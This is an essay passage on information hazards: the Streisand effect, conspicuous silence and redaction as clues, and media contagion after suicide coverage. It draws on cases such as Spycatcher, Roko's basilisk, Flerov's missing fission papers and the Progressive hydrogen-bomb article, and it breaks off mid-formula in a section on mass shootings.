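Suppression can also make people angry without spreading the information much. In 2012 a Scottish council banned nine-year-old Martha Payne from photographing her school lunches for her blog. The national press took up the story, the education minister called the ban "daft", and the council soon lifted it. But the blog had already received three million hits in two months, so it is hard to tell how many readers the ban added.

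Showing a Streisand effect therefore requires the same comparison as counterfactual risk. More people must have seen the material after the attempt to suppress it than would have seen it otherwise, and nobody can observe the second number. Streisand's case is unusually clear because almost nobody had looked at the picture beforehand, and it had no other reason to become popular that month.

### Why suppression attracts readers

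Many people enjoy watching a fight, and they learn what it is about as they follow it. In 2003 Fox News sued the comedian Al Franken for using its slogan "fair and balanced" in a book title. Fox lost, and the publicity took the book to the top of the bestseller lists. People could find the quarrel funny without thinking that Fox was hiding something.

Trying to suppress material also suggests that it is worth having, because people rarely go to that trouble over something worthless. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that visible censorship signals that a government is trying to hide something and can draw people towards it. In 2013 French intelligence forced the deletion of a Wikipedia article about a military radio station at Pierre-sur-Haute. Few people would otherwise have looked up the station, but other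 editors reposted the article and it became the most-viewed page on the site. Observers can sometimes learn as much from a refusal or a gap, but here the agency had pointed to the article itself.

The signal is weaker if the censor suppresses things routinely. If an agency asked Wikipedia to delete every article about radio masts, its requests would reveal little about any one mast.

Coercion also provokes people into spreading material they might not otherwise care about. In 2010, after the American government pressed internet companies to cut off WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, activists set up hundreds of copies of the site. Others had done the same a decade earlier with DeCSS, a program for unlocking DVDs. Jansen and Martin quote the Roman historian Tacitus, who wrote that people eagerly sought out some writings banned by Nero when it was dangerous to own them, and forgot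 them once they were easy to get.

In each of these cases, an audience learned of the attempt at suppression. Someone who quietly asks a host to remove a file avoids a public quarrel. Giving a reason may reduce resentment, but it can also give people more reason to think the file matters.

### How censors avoid a backlash

Jansen and Martin argue that whether censorship causes a Streisand effect depends on the tactics of both censors and their opponents. Their model comes from research on how powerful people limit outrage over injustices such as police beatings and massacres. They list five tactics that censors use and a way to counter each one.

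| What the censor does | What opponents do |
|---|---|
| Hides the censorship itself | Expose it |
| Disparages the person censored | Show that the person and the material have value |
| Reinterprets events by lying, playing down the consequences, blaming others or using a favourable description | Describe what happened as an injustice |
| Uses courts, inquiries or complaint procedures to give an appearance of justice | Distrust those procedures and appeal to the public |
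| Threatens or rewards the people involved | Resist the threats and refuse the rewards |

Streisand could use few of these tactics. A celebrity's lawsuit was hard to hide, and she did not try to disparage Adelman. Her demand for $50 million might have frightened him into giving way, but only if nobody else had heard about it. Once people heard, the sum made them angrier.

Censorship works best when it is hidden, but the secrecy can fail quickly. In 2009 the commodity trader Trafigura obtained an order that barred the *Guardian* from reporting a question in the British Parliament about toxic waste in the Ivory Coast, and from mentioning that the order existed. The *Guardian* published a statement that it could not report a parliamentary question. Twitter users worked out which one overnight, and Trafigura withdrew the order by midday.

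Other cover-ups have lasted for years. Nicky Hager, a New Zealand investigator, published a book in 1996 about Echelon, an American-led system for intercepting communications. The book reached a small audience already worried about surveillance, and most of the public learned of such programmes only from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. For about 15 years, American officials denied rumours of a CIA plot to have the mafia kill Fidel Castro, and treated reporters who pursued them as cranks. By the time a Senate inquiry confirmed the plot in 1975, Watergate had already exhausted much of the public's outrage.

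Jansen and Martin's model explains less when the public agrees with the censor. Many people will defend a schoolgirl's lunch blog, but hardly anyone will campaign to keep a nerve gas recipe online. A dispute over the recipe could still interest people, and an official's alarm would suggest that the recipe works.

### Spycatcher

In the mid-1980s Peter Wright, a former officer of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, wrote a memoir called *Spycatcher*. The British government sued in Australia, where he lived, to block publication, and obtained orders in England that stopped newspapers from printing his allegations. It lost the Australian case in 1987. An American publisher released the book that July, it became a bestseller, and British travellers carried copies home. In October 1988 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to continue restraining the newspapers, because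 publication abroad had already destroyed the secrecy the government wanted to protect. The book sold more than a million copies, far more than a retired official's memoirs usually do.

The government had a reason to continue after it had lost control of the text. It maintained that intelligence officers owe the Crown a lifelong duty of confidence, and other officers thinking of writing memoirs could see what Wright had been through. A censor may accept a Streisand effect on one document to deter people from publishing others.

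Some people accept the same trade-off for a principle. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard who wanted Google to stop showing old notices about his debts, won his case in Europe's highest court in 2014. Thousands of web pages now mention him and the debts, but his victory let many other people quietly have links to old stories removed.

### What researchers have measured

Nabi's *R̶e̶s̶i̶s̶t̶a̶n̶c̶e̶ censorship is futile* (2014) tests whether government censorship produces the Streisand effect, using public data from Pakistan and Turkey. Pakistan blocked YouTube for a few days in February 2008 over the trailer for *Fitna*, a film that had offended many Muslims. Google searches for the film's title within Pakistan rose sharply after the block, although the trailer had been online since January. In Turkey, searches for the name of an anonymous user who leaked recordings of the prime minister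 peaked when the government blocked the audio site SoundCloud, months after the leaks began.

These cases are suggestive, but a scandal that is growing anyway can cause both the block and the searches. In two other Pakistani cases, the upload and the block came so close together that Nabi could not tell which had caused the surge. He obtained viewing figures for only one video, a recording of the Turkish prime minister that went online in February 2014 and drew most of its viewers around the time of the blocks in March.

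Nabi also concludes that blocking YouTube did not reduce its use, but his own table gives reason to doubt this. YouTube was the fourth most popular site in Pakistan in 2011. After the government blocked it indefinitely in September 2012, it ranked between ninth and eleventh on every date for which he had data. In Turkey it ranked eighth during a long ban and third after the ban ended. Both governments failed to keep people off YouTube, but they probably reduced the number who used it.

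Roberts and her colleague Will Hobbs studied China's sudden block of Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after pro-democracy protests began in Hong Kong. The block drove many users off the site but still backfired. In their sample of public posts tagged with locations in mainland China, the average number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. This was not a Streisand effect, because the block attracted no new users to Instagram.

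The 53% who stayed had to use a virtual private network, or VPN, which lets people reach blocked sites by connecting through a computer abroad. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth in the Chinese download rankings for iPhones. With a VPN, people could also reach sites that China had blocked for years. Twitter sign-ups in mainland China rose by more than 600% that day, and many readers visited blocked Wikipedia pages, including some on the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square. The protests do not explain the jump, because it came on the day of the block, and Twitter use in Hong Kong did not rise in the same way.

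Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It can happen just because people want to keep a habit, even if they feel no anger or curiosity about the banned material. The same could happen on a small scale if a host closed a popular chemistry forum and some of its harmless members moved to a site that also carried instructions for poisons.

Governments also try to silence people by punishing them. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, Pan and Siegel (2020) studied well-known Saudis whom the state had imprisoned for what they wrote online, using Google searches and more than 300 million tweets from 2010 to 2017. They found that imprisonment deterred the prisoners from further dissent but drew public attention to them and their causes. Their followers criticised the ruling family more and called for a change of regime, and other prominent critics carried on. These findings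 are weaker evidence about technical documents, which do not win supporters by being persuasive.

On 14 October 2020 Twitter stopped users from posting links to a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden, whose father was running for president. Zignal Labs, a media-tracking company, counted about 5,500 shares of the story every 15 minutes before the block and about 10,000 shortly afterwards. Twitter abandoned the block within days. The count has no comparison group, so it doesn't prove the Streisand effect, although people often cite it as proof. Shares of a damaging story about a candidate three weeks before an election might have risen as much that afternoon anyway.

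### Banned books

The best-designed of these studies, *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025), uses lending records for 38 states from a large library supplier, covering January 2021 to June 2022. School districts and public libraries were removing large numbers of books about race, gender and sexuality at the time. The study compares lending of the 25 most frequently banned titles, each banned more than five times, with lending of 349 other books that had been about equally popular beforehand but dealt with different subjects.

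In the four months before each title was first banned, lending of the banned books and the comparison books followed the same trend. In the six months after, lending of the banned books rose by about 12% relative to the comparison books. Lending rose by nearly as much in states that had banned nothing, so publicity must have spread beyond the places where the bans happened. The whole increase came from books by lesser-known authors, whose lending rose by about 25%. Lending of books by established authors did not change, since people who already knew of an author had less to learn from a ban.

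A school district's ban on a book barely limits access, since readers can still find it in a bookshop or in the next town. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues could not observe lending in the libraries that imposed the bans, where it may well have fallen, and they warn that their results do not extend to a nationwide ban. Removing a dangerous file from its only host is closer to a nationwide ban. It might attract the same publicity, but the new readers could not get the file unless someone had kept a copy.

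Of the 468 banned books in the study, the top 25, or about one in nineteen, gained in lending as a group. The bans had no measurable effect on lending for the other 443. Most of these had been banned only in batches of eight or more, and newspapers and Twitter users paid them much less attention.

### How often suppression backfires

Famous examples of the Streisand effect are poor evidence of how common it is, because people mostly hear about suppression attempts that backfire. Jansen and Martin make this point about their own collection of cases, which has no control group, and add that the most successful censorship is unknown by definition. They think the powerful usually prevail in everyday life, for instance when schools and employers ban things and nobody makes a fuss.

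Counting suppression attempts would help, but most leave no public trace. Copyright notices like those Cox received almost never make the news. They are not a fair sample of attempts to hide secrets, however, because people who download a pirated song already know they want it.

Europe's right to have links removed offers a slightly better sample. After Google dropped news articles from searches for certain people's names, some newspapers republished lists of the affected articles, which should have made a backlash more likely. Researchers identified 80 of the people who had asked for the removals and tracked mentions of their names for two months before and after. Of the 44 with Twitter data, 20 became more visible after the republication and 24 became less visible, although the increases were larger on average than the decreases. Google searches rose for 10 names and fell for 12.

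The samples of libraries and European names suggest that most attempts at suppression attract little or no lasting attention, while a minority attract a lot. Neither sample involved dangerous information, and no one has a reliable estimate of how often attempts to suppress such information attract lasting attention.

### When only a few readers matter

Even if suppression rarely caused national scandals, someone handling dangerous material would still have to consider who might see it. Nearly all of the 420,000 people who downloaded the picture of Streisand's house were merely curious. If she was worried about a stalker, it mattered more whether he had downloaded the picture than how many other people had.

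In an invented example, 40 people in the world have both the skill and the wish to misuse a certain laboratory method, and five of them know where to find it. A newspaper story about a row over the method's removal reaches three million readers, including two of the other 35 people. A thread complaining about the removal on a specialist forum reaches only 200 readers, but 15 of them are among the 35. The newspaper story alone would raise the number of dangerous people who know about the method from five to seven, and the thread alone would raise it to 20, but only the newspaper story would appear on a list of Streisand effects.

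Small communities do react this way. A diving company in the Maldives once sued the owners of a scuba forum over users' claims that its equipment was unsafe. The national press took no interest, but divers around the world heard about the lawsuit and learned that the company had recently changed its name. The company's only customers were divers, so the news reached the people it depended on for business.

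When a moderator deletes a post from a specialist forum, the people who notice are the ones who understand the subject.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko published a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. He argued that a future superintelligent machine, even a benevolent one, might punish people who had known they could help create it and had not done so. The threat could influence only people who had thought about it, so if his argument was right, the post was a rare kind of information hazard that put its own readers at risk.

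Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded and moderated the site, replied by calling Roko an idiot. He deleted the post and the discussion below it, and banned the subject from the forum for several years.

Copies of the post survived elsewhere, and the ban attracted more interest than the argument itself. Most other LessWrong posts from that summer remain unknown outside the forum, but RationalWiki, a website that debunks pseudoscience, wrote this one up under the name "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical creature that kills with a look. In 2014 *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time, and the webcomic *xkcd* joked about it. The musician Grimes named a character in a 2015 video "Rococo Basilisk".

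Nobody knows how far Roko's post would have spread if Yudkowsky had left it alone, since the idea of eternal punishment by a machine has some appeal in itself. But a quarrel, a ban that annoyed people, and a prominent writer on the dangers of AI who seemed frightened by the post all gave onlookers reasons to take an interest.

Many outsiders took the deletion as a sign that Yudkowsky and his readers believed the argument, but in a 2014 Reddit comment he wrote that it had never occurred to him that the post was correct. He had worried that it was close to other ideas that might be dangerous, and he thought none of them could benefit anyone. He also said he had been shocked that the poster, believing he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, promptly made it public.

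If Yudkowsky was right that the argument was wrong, the attention did little damage beyond upsetting some anxious readers. The post would also not count as an information hazard, because Bostrom's definition covers only true information. Deleting a post shows what the moderator fears, and onlookers who cannot judge the material may mistake that fear for evidence that it is true. The ban made this mistake harder to correct, because it also stopped LessWrong's members from explaining on the site why the argument failed.

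## Silence and redaction as clues to a secret

When Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post, he silenced someone else, and the quarrel spread the idea. People can also give a secret away by going silent themselves. If a laboratory publishes every month for years and then stops, a rival who reads its papers may wonder why. This is a conspicuous silence, meaning an absence, refusal or redaction from which an observer can infer that a secret exists or where it lies.

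A conspicuous silence gives a few attentive people a reason to look for the suppressed material, whereas the Streisand effect usually exposes such material to a large audience.

### Working out what a gap means

How much an observer should infer from a gap depends on how often such gaps appear when there is no secret. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival country has a secret weapons programme in some field of physics. If the programme exists, the country's physicists will stop publishing with probability 0.8. If it does not, they will stop with probability 0.05, perhaps because a leading professor has retired. When the papers stop, Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

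(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.04 / 0.0875 ≈ 46%

Among 100 such fields, 5 would hide a programme. Papers would stop in 4 of those 5 and in about 5 of the other 95, so nearly half of the silent fields would hide a programme. Continued publication would lower the analyst's estimate from 5% to about 1%.

Now suppose the country is at war and most of its physicists have left their universities to work on radar and explosives. Papers would then stop with probability 0.7 even without a secret programme. The same calculation gives 0.04 / 0.705, or about 6%, so the analyst has learned almost nothing from the silence.

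To hide a programme, a government therefore also has to keep quiet when it has nothing to hide. To disguise 5 programmes among the 100 fields, the number of harmless fields that fall silent has to rise from about 5 to about 67, so researchers in more than 60 fields can no longer see each other's results. The silence also has to begin before the programme does, because a rule that a government adopts in the week it starts a programme is itself a clue.

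### Flerov and the missing fission papers

Physicists tried to hide their work on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that powers an atomic bomb, before any government told them to. Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, that in the spring of 1939 a group of physicists, with Niels Bohr's help, asked colleagues to stop publishing data. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused, and publication continued for about another year. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in all American scientific journals, mainly because of uranium. According to the historian Spencer Weart, the physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete only more than a year after the first attempt.

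In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, working in Leningrad, discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger. By 1942 Flerov was an officer in the Red Army. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he came across a batch of recent foreign journals and saw that the articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work.

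Flerov was right, but the gap alone was weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, Soviet nuclear research had itself stopped in 1941 because most physicists were doing war work, so a foreigner reading Soviet journals could have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong. American scientific publishing was also shrinking generally. TIME reported that scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one.

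Flerov's starting estimate was higher than 5%, however. He had already been urging his colleagues to resume fission research, and the missing papers made him more determined. Someone who thought an American project 30% likely, and who expected few papers to vanish without one, would have raised that estimate to 87% on seeing the gap. With the wartime figure of 0.7 for the chance of papers vanishing without a project, the estimate would have risen only to 33%.

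He also had a more specific clue, because no American had responded to his own discovery. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes the American weapons physicist Herbert York, who thought this lack of response helped convince the Soviets. The blog adds that Stalin's 1939 pact with Hitler gave the Americans another reason not to reply.

It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw Flerov's letter, which is often credited with starting the Soviet bomb. His spies had meanwhile obtained a British report that concluded a bomb was feasible. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, date the first intelligence about the British and American efforts to shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. The journals' silence therefore probably did the Allies little harm, and it kept measurements from both Germany and the Soviet Union. Publishing would have revealed the same interest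 in fission along with the data.

### When a refusal counts as an answer

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out what happens when people can prove something about themselves but do not have to. Suppose ten people are selling used cars, and each has an inspection report with a different score from 1 to 10. Each seller can show the report or keep it private, but cannot forge it.

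If ten cars score from 1 to 10 and buyers assume that a car without a report is average, they will pay for a score of 5.5, so the owners of cars scoring 6 or more show their reports. Buyers now know that the remaining cars score between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so the owners of the 4 and the 5 show theirs. The average falls to 2, so the owner of the 3 shows his, followed by the owner of the 2. Only the owner of the worst car has nothing to gain from showing his report, and buyers can infer that a car without one scores 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

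It stops early if showing the report is expensive, or if some sellers never had an inspection and buyers cannot tell which. It also stops if all ten sellers agree beforehand to show nothing and keep their agreement, although the owner of the best car has a strong reason to break it.

If a government agency says "we have no such records" whenever that is true, every refusal to answer reveals that records exist. American agencies can avoid this by giving what lawyers call a Glomar response. The name comes from the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the Central Intelligence Agency used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of the agency's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that any existed.

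The reply "we can neither confirm nor deny" protects a secret only if officials also give it when there is nothing to find. If an agency answers "no" to easy questions and saves this reply for awkward ones, the reply reveals that there is something to find. Consistent use has a drawback for the public, since a citizen with no file gets the same reply as a citizen under surveillance, and an agency can use it to hide a mistake as easily as a legitimate secret.

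Some companies use unravelling on purpose. American law can forbid a company to reveal that it has received certain secret demands for its customers' data. A company that has received none may therefore say so every year, in a statement known as a warrant canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. If the statement is missing one year, customers can infer that the company has probably received a demand. Reddit, the discussion site, dropped such a sentence from the report it published in March 2016, and its chief executive told users that he had been advised not to say anything either way. Users could not tell whom any demand concerned. A cautious lawyer might also have removed the sentence when there was no demand, which is one reason a missing canary is weaker evidence than a plain statement.

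### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the American government tried to stop a small magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. Morland had pieced together a description of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. The government read the Atomic Energy Act as making such information secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen had worked it out. A judge barred publication on 9 March, and the ban lasted about six months.

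The case resembles a Streisand effect, since the government was silencing somebody else and the press covered it heavily. But the government also provided confirmation that Morland could not have supplied. DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981), four physicists who took the magazine's side, describe in *Born Secret* how they read his draft before the government intervened. They thought its general layout reasonable, but could not tell whether it matched a real warhead, or even one that would work. Then the government filed public affidavits that called Morland's description essentially correct, though incomplete. In the extracts the magazine printed as *The United States vs. The Progressive*, one witness identified particular lines as describing, "very qualitatively", the idea behind the first successful American hydrogen bombs.

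DeVolpi and colleagues thought Morland's account had essentially no value to another country without official verification. A foreign weapons designer has many plausible sketches to choose from, and he could learn from the affidavits which one was worth his time.

The government could hardly have won without confirming that the article was accurate. The Supreme Court had set a very high standard for banning a publication in advance, and a mistaken account of a bomb could not do the kind of damage that would meet it. The judge had arranged for the parties to file sensitive material in secret, which would have kept the confirmation from the public, but the government included the confirmation in open filings.

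When DeVolpi and colleagues pointed this out in a letter to Senator John Glenn, his committee took five or six weeks to send the letter to the Department of Energy, which promptly classified it. A student newspaper in Berkeley published it anyway. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, had meanwhile started a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. He submitted the entries for clearance and promised that the first one the department classified would win. If a design was good, the department would have had to either release it or reveal, by classifying it, that it was good.

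Hansen then described his own design in a letter to another senator. The department classified that too, but a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case. Four days later the *Chicago Tribune* reported that officials were looking for leaks because they had found significant similarities between Hansen's letter and the government's secret briefs. DeVolpi and Marsh, who had clearance to read the briefs, could not find them, but anyone without clearance would have taken the story as a sign that Hansen's design was close to the real one.

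When The Progressive finally printed the article, its editors claimed that the attempt to suppress it had disclosed far more technical information than the article itself contained. They had an interest in saying so, and the practical harm was probably small. DeVolpi and colleagues estimated that a country starting from Morland's article would still need to spend billions of dollars on development, and noted that ordinary atomic bombs were destructive enough for most small states.

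### Blurred maps and leaked lists

Blurring a place on a map also shows people where to look. In 2018 Matt Korda, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, searched the satellite pictures on Yandex Maps, a Russian service, for deliberately blurred patches. He found more than 300, all in Israel and Turkey, ranging from airfields and nuclear facilities to small buildings in city blocks. He could then find each place on Google Earth, where the picture was less sharp but not blurred. Four of the patches covered sites he had already identified, from radar interference, as Israeli missile batteries, and he took the blurring as confirmation.

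Matt Korda's *Widespread Blurring of Satellite Images Reveals Secret Facilities*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, calls Yandex's blurring of military sites in Israel and Turkey a prime example of the Streisand effect. It is a better example of conspicuous silence, because the pictures did not spread and Korda found the sites from the blurs without any public dispute. His claim that the blurs revealed every significant military facility in both countries goes too far, since he could not count bases that nobody had asked Yandex to hide.

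Images of Israel have been obscured both uniformly and selectively. A 1997 American law kept American companies from publishing detailed images of the country, and in practice they stopped at a resolution of about two metres. The limit affected everyone who used the maps, but it did not single out any building. Yandex generally followed the same standard but also blurred military bases, which marked them out.

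Selective blurring reveals less when everyone already knows the location. France asked Google to obscure its prisons after a gangster escaped by helicopter, and because the prisons' locations were public, the blur could hide their yards without exposing a secret site. Korda told Quartz's *Every significant military facility in Israel and Turkey was just exposed* that blurring also worked for secret sites before anyone with an internet connection could check another source. Israel's official map avoids a visible gap by showing invented farms and deserts where the country's bases stand, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Israel’s Official Map Replaces Military Bases with Fake Farms and Deserts*, but a reader who compares it with a satellite image will find the mismatch.

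A blocklist, the list of web pages that a filter must refuse to show, can lead readers to all the pages it is meant to hide. In March 2009 WikiLeaks published what it said was the Australian communications regulator's secret blocklist, with more than 2,000 addresses. The regulator disputed that the list was its own. Many of the pages concerned child abuse, so the leak gave people who wanted such material an index to it. The leak also allowed critics to discover that the list included a Queensland dentist's website, an entry nobody could have challenged while the list stayed secret.

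Regulators can distribute fingerprints instead of addresses, so that a filter can recognise a banned page while a person who opens the list sees only strings of characters. This works badly if outsiders can guess the addresses. In 2014 someone recovered nearly all the entries on a German blocklist by matching its fingerprints against ones they had computed for many known websites.

### What redactions give away

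Readers can see from a redaction where something is missing, and often roughly how long it is. In an electronic document, a black box drawn over a sentence may cover the words without deleting them. In December 2025 the US Justice Department released a large set of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and readers found they could recover hidden text in some of them by copying it from under the black boxes and pasting it elsewhere.

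Redaction can also fail when someone has an earlier version. The first edition of Smyth's history, which the US Army issued in August 1945, disclosed in one sentence that an unforeseen effect had almost stopped the reactors at Hanford from working. The edition that Princeton University Press published that September omitted the sentence. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish checked the Russian translation, supposedly based on the Princeton text, and found the missing sentence word for word. Whether the cut drew the Soviets' attention is unknown, but anyone who compared the two editions would have seen that the Americans regretted publishing that sentence.

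Developers of advanced AI models face similar choices in their safety reports. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish safety documents, but lets them redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit. If a developer cites public safety for removing a passage from a chapter on biological weapons, that suggests it thinks the text could help an attacker. A reader with access to the model can start asking it questions the same day, whereas Flerov could only write a letter.

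A missing test result is a stronger clue if the developer published the result of the same test for its previous model, because readers will assume, as the car buyers did, that the developer would have published a reassuring score. A developer can weaken the clue by withholding the details of dangerous tests for every model, including harmless models. Outsiders then lose the evidence they need to check its safety claims, unless the developer lets an independent reviewer read the full version and say publicly whether the redactions are justified.

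## Media contagion: what research on suicide and mass shootings shows

Flerov already wanted his country to study fission when he noticed the missing papers. Similarly, an attention hazard can help people who already mean harm choose a method. Publicity may also change what people want to do. Media contagion is a rise in an act after media coverage of similar acts. Researchers have studied it most thoroughly in suicide and argued about it most in mass shootings. For both, they can compare coverage with the number of later acts, which is rarely possible for dangerous technology.

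### How coverage could lead to imitation

Coverage could lead to imitation in at least four ways. Some people identify with the person in the story, for example because they admired a singer and recognise her troubles as their own. Some take the person as a model to copy. The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people can learn aggression by watching others, including on television. People can learn about methods from coverage. Coverage can also change norms, making an act seem a usual or acceptable response to trouble.

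These mechanisms would affect the statistics differently. If identification matters, suicides should rise most among people who resemble the person in the story. If coverage only tells people about a method, some may switch to it from another, and the total need not change. A change in norms could affect people who had no interest in the person who died. Someone may copy the person in the story years later, and a count covering only the few weeks after the story would miss it.

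### Suicide after celebrity deaths

The Werther effect is a rise in suicides after media coverage of a suicide. The sociologist David Phillips named it in 1974 after Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which people had blamed for deaths among young men in Europe. He reported that suicides in Britain and the United States rose after newspapers publicised a suicide, and rose more when the story got more publicity.

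Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, combined the studies published since then. They found 31 that compared suicides before and after non-fictional coverage and followed up for two months or less. They based their main estimates on the 20 with a lower risk of bias.

| Coverage | Deaths counted | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
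|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | +13% | +8% to +18% | 14 |
| A celebrity's suicide, with the method | Suicides by the same method | +30% | +18% to +44% | 11 |
| One more article on suicide of any kind | All suicides | +0.2% | −0.3% to +0.8% | 5 |

Suppose 100 people in a region die by suicide in an ordinary month, 20 of them by the method a celebrity then uses. If suicides then rose by 13% overall and by 30% for that method, there would be 13 extra deaths, 6 of them by that method. Information about the method could not account for the other 7. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also conclude that the effect goes beyond learning how the celebrity died.

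Identification with the person who died probably explains part of the rise in suicides after a celebrity's suicide is reported. Suicides rose by 17% in the studies of entertainers and by 8% in those of other celebrities, some of whom were little-known regional politicians. In *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, Ha and Yang (2021) found 16.4% more suicides in South Korea within a day of the reports, using daily figures from 2005 to 2018. People responded more strongly to the death of a celebrity of their own sex.

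The 13% figure may be somewhat too high. Studies that found little or no effect seem to be missing from the published literature. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides* points out that researchers often chose which celebrities to study and may have picked those whose deaths seemed to have had an impact. Three of the 14 studies concerned the same American actor, and when Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues kept only the best of those three, the estimate fell to 10%. None of the studies could prove cause, because nobody can assign newspapers at random to report a death. But a rise in suicides within days, larger for the same method and among people of the same sex as the celebrity, is hard to explain without the coverage.

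The figure for general reporting does not show that ordinary stories are harmless. It measures the change per extra article, usually over the following day, and its upper limit of 0.8% would add up if fifty articles appeared at once. It also averages very different articles, so the effects of harmful and helpful ones may cancel out.

Coverage of a suicide could lead people who already have suicidal thoughts to act, or it could lead others to start having them. *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* uses a model of how suicidal thoughts spread to separate these two effects after a celebrity's death in 2014. It estimates that the memory of people who had died led those with suicidal thoughts to act at three times the earlier rate, and led others to start having such thoughts at more than a thousand times the earlier rate. These are inferences from deaths and calls to a crisis line,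 and a thousandfold rise can still be small in absolute terms if the starting rate was close to zero.

### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

On 31 March 2017 Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama series about a teenage girl who takes her own life. Bridge and colleagues reported a marked rise in suicides among American boys aged 10 to 17 that lasted nine months. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, objected that suicide among boys was already increasing. After removing the national trend, he found that the rise among boys in April was no larger than the rise in March, before the release, and he found no effect in later months. Among girls, he found a small rise in April that could have been due to chance.

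Bridge and colleagues replied that promotion of the series could have caused contagion in March. In his second article, Romer called it implausible that advertisements would have as much effect as the series, or that a girl's story would affect only boys. The Korean finding about celebrities of the same sex supports him on the second point. His reanalysis does not show that the series was harmless, and he thought the figures for girls might reflect a mixture of harm and protection.

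Other evidence on the series is also mixed. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of 27 studies, reports more suicidal thoughts among vulnerable viewers, but also less stigma and greater willingness to seek help. According to *Suicide portrayal in the Canadian media*, internet searches related to suicide rose by 19% in the three weeks after the series was released, and included searches for both methods and crisis lines.

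### Stories of coping and reporting guidelines

Coverage can also protect people. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies showing that stories about someone who came through a suicidal crisis can reduce suicidal thoughts and deaths. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is about to take his own life when others talk him out of it. A song by the rapper Logic, whose title was the phone number of the American crisis line, substantially increased calls to the line.

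The World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention publish guidelines for journalists on covering suicide, last updated in 2023. None of the 14 recommendations is to stop covering it. The two organizations advise journalists to say where to find help, such as the 988 line in the United States or Samaritans on 116 123 in Britain and Ireland, and to report how people have coped. They advise against describing the method, naming the place, giving details of a note, reducing the death to a single cause or making it the top story. Most guidelines of this kind are voluntary, although some press bodies include them in their codes.

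The best-known test took place in Vienna. Suicides on the city's underground railway rose from 1984 to 1987, while newspapers covered them sensationally. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention issued guidelines and asked journalists to minimise their coverage. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* reports 19 suicides and attempts in the first half of that year and 3 in the second.

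A measure introduced after an unusual rise will often be followed by a fall, whether or not it works, but a return to normal would not explain why the number of suicides stayed low for years. More awkwardly, one of the Vienna studies found no significant association between clusters of suicides and media reports. According to *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, Vienna is also the only place where anyone has tested reporting guidance at a single site, so there is no second city to compare it with.

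Scotti Requena and colleagues combined 15 before-and-after studies of guidelines for reporting on suicide, covering 11 countries. After the guidelines came out, the share of stories that left out the method rose by about a third in relative terms, and the share that gave accurate facts about suicide and its prevention rose by about half. Stories about suicide were no less likely to be the top story or to be repeated. Only three studies counted suicides, and their combined estimate was a 3% fall, with an uncertainty range from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. The largest fall was in Austria, especially in regions where the press had worked closely with the guidelines' developers.

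The effect of even very successful guidelines might be impossible to detect in annual figures. Suppose a country has one celebrity suicide a year, and coverage of it would raise suicides by 13% for a month. If journalists followed the guidelines and this prevented the whole rise, the annual total would fall by only about 1%. There is therefore much better evidence that certain details do harm than that asking journalists to leave them out saves lives.

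### Mass shootings

Coverage might encourage mass shootings in the same way, but the evidence is much weaker. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, used a model in which each killing temporarily raises the chance of another:

expected killings on a day = background rate + S × (the combined remaining influence of past killings)

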